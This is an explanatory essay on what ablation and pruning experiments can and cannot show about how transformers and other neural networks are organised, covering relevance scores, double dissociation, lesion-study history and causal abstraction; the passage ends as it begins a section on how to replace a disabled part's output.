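# Inferring how a neural network is organised from the benchmark scores it loses when parts are removed

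## What ablation and pruning studies measure

In an ablation study, researchers disable one part of a trained neural network, test the damaged network, and compare its score with that of the intact network. If the score falls, the part contributed something to it. Researchers have drawn much larger conclusions from such experiments, including that certain layers store facts, that language and reasoning occupy separate parts of a network, and even that intelligent systems in general are organised this way. Whether falling scores support these conclusions depends on how the researchers disabled the part, which tests they chose, what they compared the damage with, and how many networks they examined.

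### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work now concerns the transformer, the type of network behind present-day language models. A transformer takes text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It first turns each token in the text into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A mid-sized model such as OLMo has 32 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

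In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe the running vector for each token as the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back in. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers up to that point.

A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head takes information from the streams of earlier tokens and adds it to the stream of the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix so that the result is the right size to add to the stream. The intermediate numbers are the MLP neurons, and there are typically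 four times as many of them as the stream has entries. If *x* is the vector entering a layer, the attention block changes it to *x′* = *x* + Attention(*x*) and the MLP block then changes it to *x′* + MLP(*x′*), where the attention term also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that these final scores can be written as a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the token itself.

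This additive design makes it possible to remove a layer and still have a working model. Without layer *k*, layer *k* + 1 receives the stream without whatever layer *k* would have added. But the terms of the sum are not independent, because every later layer computes its addition from an altered input. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that the damage therefore cascades, which is why they expected removing early layers to do more damage than removing late ones. A measured drop in score thus combines the loss of layer *k*'s own contribution with the effects of all the changes downstream, including any that compensated for the loss.

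### Ablation, pruning, benchmark, scoring rule

Ablation means disabling part of a trained network while it runs, to see how the output changes. The part may be a layer, a head or a neuron, and there are several ways to disable it, from setting its output to zero to substituting its output from a different input. Pruning means removing parts permanently, usually to make the network smaller. The operation can be identical, and papers often use the words interchangeably. But pruning is sometimes followed by a short round of retraining, which Gromov and colleagues call "healing", and this matters a great deal when interpreting the results.

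Healing a pruned model means training it further, so a score taken afterwards describes a different network. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of a model's layers and healed it. They found that choosing which layers to remove at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully. The healed score reflects what the remaining layers can learn to do, so it is poor evidence about what the removed layers used to do.

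A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a scoring rule turns the model's answers into a number. One benchmark can have several scoring rules. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied three to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving. The first compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, the second uses the probability of the answer as a continuation of the text, and the third checks the final answer after the model has written freely. Different layers appeared to matter under different rules, which is one source of the ongoing dispute over whether deep layers contribute much.

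### A minimal study

In the basic experiment, researchers first measure the intact model's score on a benchmark. They then disable each layer in turn and measure the score again, restoring each layer before disabling the next. They repeat this with other benchmarks. The results form a table with a row for each layer and a column for each benchmark. The example below uses invented scores for an imaginary four-layer model.

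| Layer removed | Arithmetic (intact 60%, guessing 0%) | Trivia (intact 70%, guessing 25%) | Yes/no reading (intact 80%, guessing 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60 (1.00) | −45 (1.00) | −30 (1.00) |
| 2 | −3 (0.05) | −20 (0.44) | −2 (0.07) |
| 3 | −30 (0.50) | −2 (0.04) | −3 (0.10) |
| 4 | −1 (0.02) | 0 (0.00) | +1 (−0.03) |

Each cell gives the change in percentage points and, in brackets, the share of the above-chance score that the model lost. In the top row, removing layer 1 reduced all three scores to chance. Arithmetic fell by twice as many points as reading because guessing gets half the reading questions right, so the reading score had less far to fall. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that layer 1 matters more for arithmetic.

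The bracketed figure is the relevance score that Hinostroza and colleagues propose. It equals 1 − (*a′* − *r*)/(*a* − *r*), where *a* is the intact model's accuracy, *a′* is its accuracy after removal and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. Any accuracy below *r* is treated as *r*. A score of 1 means the model lost all its accuracy above guessing, 0 means its accuracy did not change, and a negative score means it improved. If the intact model does no better than guessing, the score is meaningless and the benchmark should be excluded.

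The experiment on OLMo used ten datasets, giving 320 combinations of layer and dataset. Removing layer 16 alone cut accuracy by 66% on average and reduced the model to chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Removing layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on the mathematics set MathInstruct and by about 1% on the programming set CodeAlpaca. In another model, Mistral, removing layer 23 raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%. Such improvements are not rare in this literature, and they make it hard to equate a layer's effect on a score with the amount of useful work it does.

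The procedure takes *N* × *T* runs of the model for *N* layers and *T* questions, so many researchers have used a shortcut that needs only *T* runs. They measure how much each layer changes the direction of its input vector, and treat layers that change it little as unimportant. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned a quarter of Llama-3-8B, the shortcut took under nine minutes on average and the full procedure took 4.6 hours. But the shortcut's ranking correlated only moderately with the measured losses for Pythia (a coefficient of 0.46 in absolute value) and hardly at all for OLMo (0.15), where it rated layer 16 as unimportant. Readers of a "layer importance" map need to know which method produced it, because a map of vector similarity is not an ablation result.

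A table of single removals also leaves out combinations. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can raise or lower the relevance of another, so the effects of single removals can't simply be added together. One response is to remove whole runs of layers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) either skipped or repeated runs of neighbouring layers in a 36-layer model, varying where each run started and ended. Accuracy collapsed whenever the run mixed layers from before and after layer 6, and skipping layers past layer 25 made little difference. The representations in the intact model also changed at those two depths. The paper calls this result, from one model and one benchmark, correlational. That is about right, because the match between accuracy and representations is suggestive, but nobody manipulated the representations to see whether the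 accuracy boundaries moved with them.

### Where the method came from

Neurologists reasoned this way long before anyone could choose which part to damage. Paul Broca in 1861 and Carl Wernicke in 1874 described patients with aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury, and two forms of it are now named after them. Speech in Broca's aphasia is halting and fragmentary, while speech in Wernicke's aphasia is fluent but makes little sense. Neurologists made their early maps of brain function by matching such deficits to the site of the injury.

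*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) switched off attention heads in language models until a classifier, trained largely on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, classified the model's retelling of *Cinderella* or its instructions for making a sandwich as aphasic. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. This reverses the order of a lesion study, which starts with an injury and observes the symptoms. Such a search can show that some damage produces the chosen symptom, but not that the heads switched off normally handle grammar. The sets of heads for different aphasias also overlapped substantially, and the paper explicitly declines to match them one-to-one with brain areas.

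Researchers began damaging artificial networks experimentally in the 1980s, when their purpose was almost the opposite of finding out what particular units do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how connectionist researchers disabled units at random and observed "graceful degradation": performance declined gradually as the damage grew, much as it does in brains. One would expect this from a network that spreads its knowledge over many units. Disabling chosen units to identify their function became common later.

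Results on image networks from 2018 and 2019 already showed most of the later difficulties. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, reviewed experiments in which neurons that responded to one class of image were hardly more important to overall accuracy than neurons with no clear preference, so what a neuron responded to was a bad guide to the effect of removing it. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a very small network to recognise handwritten digits, with only 20 units in its first hidden layer, and removed the units one by one. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 points and severely damaged recognition of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing unit 19 lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly on the digit 1. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved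 recognition of 5s by 5.7 points. Removing two units together did more harm than expected from their separate effects.

In language models, researchers shifted their attention to whole layers, partly because removing them saves money. Gromov and colleagues removed progressively longer runs of layers and found that MMLU accuracy barely moved until a threshold, then dropped abruptly to chance. The threshold was 45 to 55% of the layers for the Llama-2 family, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. The healed models' error in predicting ordinary text rose slowly and steadily through the same range, so whether a network degrades gradually can depend on what is measured.

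Their paper also states an inference that others leave implicit: if removing a layer does not hurt performance on a set of questions, the weights in that layer are not necessary for storing the knowledge those questions need. This is fair as worded, at least for the removal they performed, but "not necessary" is weaker than "not involved". Two layers might both hold the same fact, in which case removing either one alone would not hurt performance.

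### Five claims from one table

People would use the imaginary model's table to support at least five different statements, and they often move from one to the next without saying so.

The weakest claim is that a part affects a score, for example that removing layer 3 lowers the arithmetic result. The table supports this directly if there were enough questions to rule out luck, but only for this model, this way of removing the layer and this scoring rule. That is enough for compression, because an engineer who wants a smaller model doesn't need to know what the discarded layers did. Hinostroza and colleagues cut a quarter of Llama-3-8B by repeatedly removing whichever layer's removal hurt performance least on the task at hand, and average accuracy over eight benchmarks fell from 70.0% to 67.5%.

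Selectivity is judged by comparing losses across a whole row. Layer 3 is selective for arithmetic only if removing it harms arithmetic more than trivia and reading, after allowing for differences in difficulty and scale. OLMo's layer 14 is a candidate because removing it causes a large loss on mathematics and almost none on code. But uneven losses may only mean that one benchmark is more fragile than the others, so researchers look for a double dissociation, in which damage elsewhere produces the reverse pattern (as it does for layer 2 in the invented table).

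To claim localisation is to say that a function depends on an identified, limited set of parts, so removing the other layers must do little harm. The claim also requires an inference from the benchmark score to the function. Song and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B look up values in a list of paired keys and values. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by as much as 80 points, while removing any later layer left it nearly perfect. They concluded that retrieval ability sits primarily in the early layers. But early removals also lowered the same model's score by up to 30 points on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. This suggests that the early layers prepare the input for everything else, and retrieval suffers along with the rest. Their finding about Qwen3-8B is more specific. Within layer 35, removing certain single heads lowered the score on school mathematics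 problems by about 60 points, while removing most of the other heads lowered it little or not at all. That narrows the search considerably, though a loss on mathematics alone does not show whether a head is for reasoning or for, say, writing out the final answer.

When several localisations fit together, they become a claim about functional organisation, meaning that the network divides its functions among its parts in a pattern one can describe. Gromov and colleagues and Song and colleagues both make a version of the claim that "knowledge is shallow and reasoning is deep". Such a claim depends on a pattern across the whole table of scores, and anyone who looks for a pattern in a table with hundreds of cells will find one. Interpretability researchers, who want to explain how a model arrives at its output, would most like to have this kind of claim, because a reliable map of the network would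 show them where to look. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) produced a more ambitious map in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they disrupted the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most to it. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks in the same domain, and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

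The last claim, universality, is that every network in some stated population has this organisation. No single table can support it, because the claim extends to other networks. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in six models and suggest that modularity "may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems". All six are large language models, trained to predict text, so generalising from them to intelligent systems is a much larger step than any of the others.

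Human brains nearly all share the same broad division of functions, so studying brains alone cannot settle whether intelligence needs that division or biology happened on it, perhaps to save energy. Finding the same division in a second kind of system that did not have to save energy would be real evidence that intelligence needs it. Other comparisons with brains have narrower aims. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) disables parts of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and measures how well what remains predicts recordings of people's brains during language comprehension, to learn whether the match depends on components that serve all languages, components specific to one, or both. Ablation is a sensible method here because the question is about those particular networks.

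## What a selective loss of performance proves

Suppose researchers remove layer 3 of the imaginary model above, and the model's arithmetic score halves while its trivia and reading scores hardly change. This result shows that layer 3 does arithmetic only if three assumptions hold. The first is that the score fell because the layer's usual output was missing, not because the ablation method fed later layers something they could not use. The second is that the model needs the missing output for arithmetic itself, not for something else that arithmetic questions require. The third is that the layer does the sums rather than supplying input to the layers that do.

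### Being needed and doing the work

A model that answers "What is 417 + 385?" has to recognise the numbers, work out that the question calls for addition, add, and write the result in a form that the scoring rule accepts. Suppose layer 3 only gathers the digits of each number, which a transformer may receive as separate tokens. Removing the layer would sharply lower the arithmetic score but barely change the trivia score, because trivia questions seldom need this step. The experiment would show that the arithmetic score depends on layer 3 under this method of ablation, but not that layer 3 does the addition.

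A part can contribute to a task without being necessary for it, as when two layers store the same fact. If an arithmetic problem requires two layers working together, removing either one ruins the score, though neither could produce the answer alone. Removing one part at a time therefore fails to reveal duplicated parts and makes every step in a sequence look equally important. Later layers can also compensate for a missing part within the same run (self-repair), which similarly hides its contribution.

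Another difficulty, raised by Millière and Buckner, is that a neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts, each of which is a pattern spread over many neurons. Disabling the neuron disturbs all of these patterns and whatever later layers compute from them. A loss on one benchmark may be only the part of this disturbance that the chosen benchmarks could detect.

### A processor with nothing hidden

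Such inferences are hard to check in a brain or a language model because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. Another team had already reconstructed the chip's 3,510 transistors and their connections from microscope photographs, accurately enough for a simulation of the chip to run commercial games.

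Jonas and Kording treated the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours. They forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on, started each game, and counted that behaviour as lost if the processor failed to draw the first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors | Share of all transistors |
|---|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 | 44.6% |
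| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44.4% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 5.7% |
| One game fails | 186 | 5.3% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from results like those in the last row that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*. The transistors make up small circuits such as adders, which add binary digits, and an adder does the same thing whichever game is running. But the games send different instructions and data through the chip, so a transistor can look specific to one game merely because the other two don't depend on it before their first frame. Jonas and Kording expect the pattern not to carry over to other games.

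Their experiment was cleaner than almost any study of a brain. The simulation was deterministic, and they damaged every transistor in turn without touching its neighbours. Better data would not have prevented the wrong conclusion.

The processor differs from a language model in a way that limits the comparison. Its games are stored outside it, in memory, so nothing would have led a transistor to specialise in one of them. A trained network stores what it has learned in its own weights, and training could produce specialised parts. Jonas and Kording also caution against generalising from processors to brains. Their result shows that a system can selectively lose a behaviour even when no part of it is devoted to that behaviour, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

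Jonas and Kording say that damage would be informative if the processor had carried out the same mathematical operation at every step, because a transistor whose loss stopped the processor would then have belonged to the machinery for that operation. But a game uses too many kinds of computation at once. They think a theory would have helped even more, since somebody who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. Most benchmarks, like the games, mix several kinds of computation. An MMLU question requires the model to read English, recall a fact, compare four options and name one of them, and a part whose removal lowers the score could belong to any of these steps.

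The size of the removed part also affects what a loss proves. In Brown (2014), *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an imaginary neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out those that have trouble with video output, and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. She concludes that a computer needs its video card to display video. She is right, because the designers put the machinery for display on one card, so the damaged part and the function have the same boundary. Brown objects that the neuropsychologist still has no idea how the card makes a picture. Jonas and Kording likewise allow that destroying the whole graphics chip might separate functions roughly, though they would not call that understanding. Nobody designed the boundaries of a transformer's layers to match arithmetic or trivia, so experimenters have to test whether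 a layer is more like a video card or a transistor.

### How one shared resource can look like two functions

Even if each benchmark tested a single function, unequal losses would not show that the functions use different parts. Suppose that two tasks draw on exactly the same ability, which has the value *θ*, and that a task of difficulty *b* is answered correctly with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*)).

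This is the logistic curve, which is flat near 0 and 1 and steepest in the middle. Suppose the ablation lowers the shared ability from 2 to 1.

| Task | Intact (*θ* = 2) | Ablated (*θ* = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*b* = −2) | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 points |
| Hard (*b* = 1) | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 points |

The ablated part served both tasks equally, but the hard task loses about eight times as many points, so a table of benchmark losses would make the part look selective for the hard task. The relevance score of Hinostroza and colleagues does not remove the problem. It corrects for how far a score can fall before it reaches chance, but the problem here comes from how steep the curve is at each task's position on it. If guessing earns nothing on either task, the easy task has lost 3% of its score and the hard one 32%.

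On a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*), both tasks lose exactly 1. Comparing log-odds would be enough if real benchmarks followed logistic curves of equal steepness, but they may not. It is safer to choose tasks on which the intact model scores about the same and to measure each at several levels of damage, because two tasks that start level can still decline at different rates. Even this fails near chance, where scores have almost no room to fall.

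Differences in benchmark difficulty may explain some of the claims about depth in language models. If reasoning benchmarks are harder than knowledge benchmarks, any general damage will tend to hurt reasoning more. But Song and colleagues compared the heads in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B on a single mathematics benchmark, so its difficulty cannot explain why a few heads mattered more than their neighbours. Those heads do matter more for that score, but they might also matter more for every other task.

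### Double dissociation

Neurologists have long known that a patient may lose one ability and keep another only because the first is harder, so they look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) gives a standard example from reading disorders. A patient called KT could read every regular word and every invented word, such as "wint", but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "tint". WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. If irregular words were merely harder, WB should have struggled with them too.

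Suppose that two tasks depend on one resource *R*, with scores *f*₁(*R*) and *f*₂(*R*) that never fall when *R* rises. Damage to part A leaves an amount *R*A, and damage to part B leaves *R*B. If *R*A is at least as large as *R*B, the network with damage A does at least as well on both tasks as the network with damage B. If *R*A is smaller, it does no better on either. Damage A therefore cannot be worse than damage B for task 1 and better for task 2. If an experiment shows that reversal, and chance did not produce it, the two tasks cannot both depend on a single resource in this way. This holds for any non-decreasing *f*₁ and *f*₂, however the tasks differ in difficulty.

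The proof compares two damaged networks on the same task. Comparing two tasks in the same damaged network, which is easy to do instead, proves much less. Here are invented scores for two tasks that again share one resource. Task 1 follows the steep curve 1/(1 + *e*^−3(*R* − 1)), and task 2 follows the shallow curve 1/(1 + *e*^−*R*/2).

| Network | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact (*R* = 4) | 100.0% | 88.1% |
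| Damage A (*R* = 2) | 95.3% (−4.7) | 73.1% (−15.0) |
| Damage B (*R* = 0) | 4.7% (−95.2) | 50.0% (−38.1) |

The columns show that damage B is worse than damage A for both tasks. The rows alone suggest a double dissociation, because damage A hurts task 2 about three times as much as task 1, while damage B hurts task 1 two and a half times as much as task 2. Bullinaria calls this pattern a weak double dissociation, and calls the mistake of inferring separate functions from it a resource artefact. The four-layer model in the earlier table passes the stricter test of comparing down the columns. Removing layer 3 lowers the arithmetic score more than removing layer 2 does (30 points against 3), and removing layer 2 lowers the trivia score more than removing layer 3 does (20 points against 2).

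Ruling out a single resource does not establish separate modules, meaning components each dedicated to one function. The psychologist Tim Shallice, whose 1988 book did much to establish the method, listed several systems without modules that could produce dissociations, including overlapping processing regions and maps in which neighbouring positions handle similar things. Dunn and Kirsner argued the same year that the inference to modules has no general justification. For example, if task 1 depends 70% on part A and 30% on part B, and task 2 depends on them in the opposite proportions, removing each part in turn produces a genuine double dissociation even though both parts serve both tasks.

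### The dispute over networks without modules

*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examines a network that learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. Small intermediate layers linked its units for letters, meaning and speech sounds, and "clean-up" units pulled a roughly correct meaning or pronunciation towards the exact one. Removing connections from the letters to the first intermediate layer mostly harmed performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mostly harmed performance on concrete words.

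Patients show the same contrast. One could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and another could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Standard reasoning would infer a module for each kind of word, as the *Commentary on Thomas* points out, but the network had neither module. Its concrete words had more features of meaning than its abstract words, so concrete words benefited more from the clean-up units, and abstract words relied more on the direct route from the letters. Plaut also found that lesions of equal size had widely varying effects. Random damage to either route could occasionally produce either deficit, so a theory based on two striking patients may be wrong.

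Chater had already argued against Shallice that double dissociations can appear in a fully distributed system, one with no separable subsystems. But the results he and Bullinaria reported in 1995 were more favourable to the traditional method. They trained networks on regular items, which followed a common rule, and irregular items, which did not. They then damaged the networks by removing units, removing connections, shrinking all the weights or adding noise to them. Performance on regular items held up better every time. Small networks could show apparent double dissociations, but these turned into single dissociations as the networks grew.

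Bullinaria explains the effect of size by comparing each hidden unit's contribution to an output unit with the total input that output unit receives. If every contribution is far smaller than the total, removing one hardly changes the output. In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total because large positive and negative ones cancelled each other, so removing one changed the output greatly and in an unpredictable direction. With 100 hidden units, very few contributions exceeded the total. Bullinaria estimates that a network needs tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before these accidental effects disappear. Some of the dramatic single-unit effects in the small digit-recognising network of Meyes and colleagues may have been accidental in the same way.

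Bullinaria thinks the apparent conflict with Plaut is mainly over the word "module". The two places that Plaut damaged contribute differently to concrete and abstract words. If any such place counts as a module, we can still infer modules from a double dissociation, but the conclusion then means very little. Bullinaria would rather drop the word, which seems good advice for ablation studies because readers interpret "there is a concrete-word module" in different ways. An ablation study can instead test a more specific claim, such as "concrete words depend more on the clean-up units".

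Another apparent exception turned out to reflect how often verbs appeared in training rather than whether they were regular. Virginia Marchman trained a network to form English past tenses and reported in 1993 that damage hurt regular verbs more than irregular ones, the reverse of what Bullinaria and Chater would expect. But her irregular verbs appeared up to 15 times as often in training. Bullinaria reproduced her result in a network with 100 hidden units by presenting some items 20 times as often as others. Frequent irregular items then withstood damage better than rare regular ones.

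Bullinaria also claims that a large network without modules can produce a genuine strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular items. The likely reason is that the relative rates at which the two kinds of item declined depended a good deal on whether he removed units or connections. This matters for comparing benchmarks because some test facts that occur constantly in training text, while others test rules that apply to cases the model has never seen. Researchers can therefore easily mistake differences in frequency and regularity for differences between knowledge and reasoning.

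In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and argued that these were the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a network at random often enough, a few of the damaged copies will do unusually badly on one task and unusually well on the other. Researchers who select those copies because they look interesting will find an apparent double dissociation.

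Defenders of the method reasonably reply that the critics are attacking a rule of proof that nobody needs. They treat a double dissociation like any other evidence and ask which hypothesis explains it best. It can still count as evidence for one hypothesis even if another could also explain it. Chater himself ends up close to this position. He denies that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, reliably uncovers cognitive structure, but he wants each case judged on its merits. Even a single dissociation can be useful. For example, some connectionist models of reading have difficulty explaining patients who read familiar words well but invented ones badly.

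Critics are right that a double dissociation doesn't logically prove that a network has the proposed organisation, but defenders are right that scientists usually work without that kind of proof. A double dissociation is stronger evidence if a network without that organisation would be unlikely to produce it. Neurologists can only guess how likely that is, but researchers with a trained network can damage it thousands of times and count how often a dissociation appears, so they have much less excuse for leaving the alternative untested. The modules that Han and colleagues report in large language models at least show the right pattern of losses.

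### Naming a function from the size of a drop

Some authors have named functions on much weaker evidence than a double dissociation. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) studied SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 30 layers. He replaced each layer's weights with the average of its neighbours' weights and measured perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on ten English sentences. The intact model's perplexity was 22.6, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 22.6 equally likely tokens. His table lists a "functional role" for every layer, and some of the entries are shown below, with layers numbered from 0.

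| Layer | Rise in perplexity | Functional role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,737% | Input parser |
| 3 | 13% | Padding |
| 8 | 2,396% | Core reasoning |
| 10 | 9,871% | Deep reasoning |
| 11 | 63,419% | Model brain |
| 28 | 212% | Output final |
| 29 | 0% | LN head boundary |

Removing layer 1 raised perplexity about as much as removing layer 8, yet the study calls layer 1 an "input parser" and says layer 8 does "core reasoning". These labels appear to come from the layers' positions, on the assumption that early layers read the input, late layers prepare the output, and the important layers in the middle do the reasoning. That assumption may be correct, but the study measured only perplexity, so it cannot show that any layer is selective for a particular function.

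Wietrzykowski's other measurements don't help establish what the layers do. He added random noise to the weights of 13 layers, then retrained each noisy layer to see how quickly the model recovered. Noise in layer 1 raised perplexity to 54.7 and noise in layer 8 raised it to 58.4, so the supposed parser and the supposed reasoner again look much alike. He also tested how well a layer's weights could be predicted from those of earlier layers, which has no bearing on parsing. Finally, he trained a new 12-layer network in stages, with more training for the layers corresponding to the important ones in SmolLM2. It reached a lower error than a network trained uniformly (0.127 against 0.599). If that result holds up, the method is useful for training, but it would be equally useful whatever the middle layers did.

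The noise experiment casts doubt on one entry in the table. Layer 29, the last, is listed as "redundant" because replacing its weights changed nothing, but adding noise to it raised perplexity from 22.6 to 1,289, a larger increase than for any other layer tested except layer 11. The replacement procedure may not have altered the first and last layers, which have a neighbour on only one side and are the only two with a change of exactly 0.0%.

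The percentages exaggerate the contrast between layers too. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so equal increases in error multiply it by equal factors. Layer 11's percentage is 23 times layer 1's, but the rise in prediction error is only about twice as large, at 6.5 compared with 3.3. Layer 11 is still the most important layer by this measure, and the finding that this model's layers differ greatly in importance is sound. Wietrzykowski acknowledges that he studied a single model and that ten sentences do not capture everything it can do, so layers he calls redundant may matter elsewhere. The same caution should apply to the label "core reasoning". To justify it, he would need to show that a layer matters more for problems that require several steps of inference than for equally difficult problems that do not.

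### What an ablation tests, stated formally

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make the limits of the method precise. Their theory concerns when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a complicated one. For an ablation meant to erase a concept, the simple model has three variables: the input *X*, a switch *Z* that is 0 when the network is intact and 1 when the part is ablated, and the output *Y*. Both *X* and *Z* act on *Y*, an arrangement known as a collider. The output is

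*Y*(*x*, *z*) = *A*(*x*) if *z* = 1 and *x* belongs to *D*,
*Y*(*x*, *z*) = *L*(*x*) otherwise.

Here *L*(*x*) is the intact network's output, *D* is the set of inputs for which the concept matters, and *A*(*x*) is the degraded behaviour expected without the concept. If the concept is "dog", *D* is the set of pictures with dogs in them, and *A* gives inaccurate captions for those pictures. The ablation fits the model if and only if the ablated network produces *A*(*x*) on *D* and *L*(*x*) on all other inputs.

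The formal account therefore requires selectivity, so an ablation fails if it also damages the captions of cats. The account also requires researchers to specify *D* and *A*. A study that starts with a benchmark and reports a fall in average accuracy has specified neither very well. Two ablations could each lower average accuracy by 20 points, even if one spoiled every question that involves carrying a digit and the other spoiled questions at random. No real network will fit such a model perfectly. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow approximate fits, which require researchers to choose how to compare outputs, which inputs and interventions to count, and how to combine the results into one number.

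The switch *Z* has only two positions, and nothing in the model represents the concept itself or the values it might take. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that ablation studies try to determine whether a network uses a concept and do not characterise how. If a network adds three numbers and some part of it holds the sum of the first two, ablating that part should produce wrong answers, but so would ablating a part that held only the first number. An interchange intervention, as they call it, is a stronger test. The experimenter runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6, records the state of the part, and inserts that state while the network works on 1 + 2 + 3. If the part holds the sum of the first two numbers, the answer should change from 6 to 12, since the network now adds 9 and 3. If it holds only the first number, the answer should be 9. Few rival explanations would predict the same wrong answer.

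Geiger and colleagues use a similar three-variable model for the opposite experiment, in which researchers cut every connection outside a chosen circuit and check that the behaviour survives. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, while ablating the circuit tests whether it is necessary. A claim of localisation ought to pass both tests. If two circuits duplicate each other, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the circuit is only one link in a chain, it is necessary but not sufficient.

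### Where the method gives the right answer

Some of the networks that people cite against lesion studies are also good evidence for them, because their builders know what is inside. Plaut's two lesion sites revealed a real division of labour. Concrete words depended more on the clean-up units because words differed in how many features they had. A researcher who knew nothing about the design and reported only that dependence would have been correct. The mistake is to infer from it that some part of the network handles only concrete words.

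Bullinaria's larger networks also lost performance in an orderly way. One of them, with 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units, learned two sets of 100 regular items and two sets of 10 irregular ones. One set of each kind appeared 20 times as often as the other. As Bullinaria removed more connections, the items that the network had learned first and most securely were the last it lost. The damage therefore showed how firmly the network had learned each kind of item, provided that the network was large and that nobody confused frequency with regularity.

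Single parts sometimes have specific functions. Jonas and Kording mention that removing individual interneurons in the worm *C. elegans*, or one identified neuron in the fly, can markedly affect behaviour. They object to inferring a part's function solely from the effect of removing it.

In language models, the better results come from researchers who start with a hypothesis about a mechanism. Millière and Buckner describe a 2021 study by Ravfogel and colleagues of how BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are old". The hypothesis was that BERT keeps track of where the clause begins and ends. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise, from a word's vector, whether the word was inside a relative clause, and used them to find the directions in the vector that carried this information. They then altered the verb's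 vector only along those directions. Making the verb look as if it were inside the clause should cause more agreement errors, and making it look as if it were outside should cause fewer. Millière and Buckner take results that match these predictions as support for the hypothesis. General damage to the network could hardly explain an intervention that reduces errors in one direction and increases them in the other.

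Induction heads are attention heads that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came after it, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence. If this description is right, removing such a head should make the model worse at continuing sequences that have appeared earlier in the text, but should have little effect on text without repetition. Researchers using this approach propose a function first and then choose a test for it, much as Jonas and Kording recommended when they suggested looking for an adder in a microprocessor.

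Researchers can also test ablation on networks whose organisation they already know. Millière and Buckner mention RASP, a programming language whose basic operations correspond to the attention and MLP blocks of a transformer. A short RASP program can be compiled into the weights of a working network, so that every step has a known location. Other researchers train transformers under constraints that allow them to translate the result back into readable code. In both cases, they can check an ablation map against the known program. A method that failed this test would be hard to trust on other networks. But the test is fairly easy, because a compiled program keeps its steps separate in a way that ordinary training doesn't require, so a method that passed might still fail on a network like OLMo.

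## Choosing how to disable part of a network

When researchers disable an attention head in a transformer, they have to replace its contribution to the residual stream with something, even if only zeros, because later layers still read that stream. The choice of replacement can change the measured loss several-fold and affect which parts look important.

### What replaces the missing output

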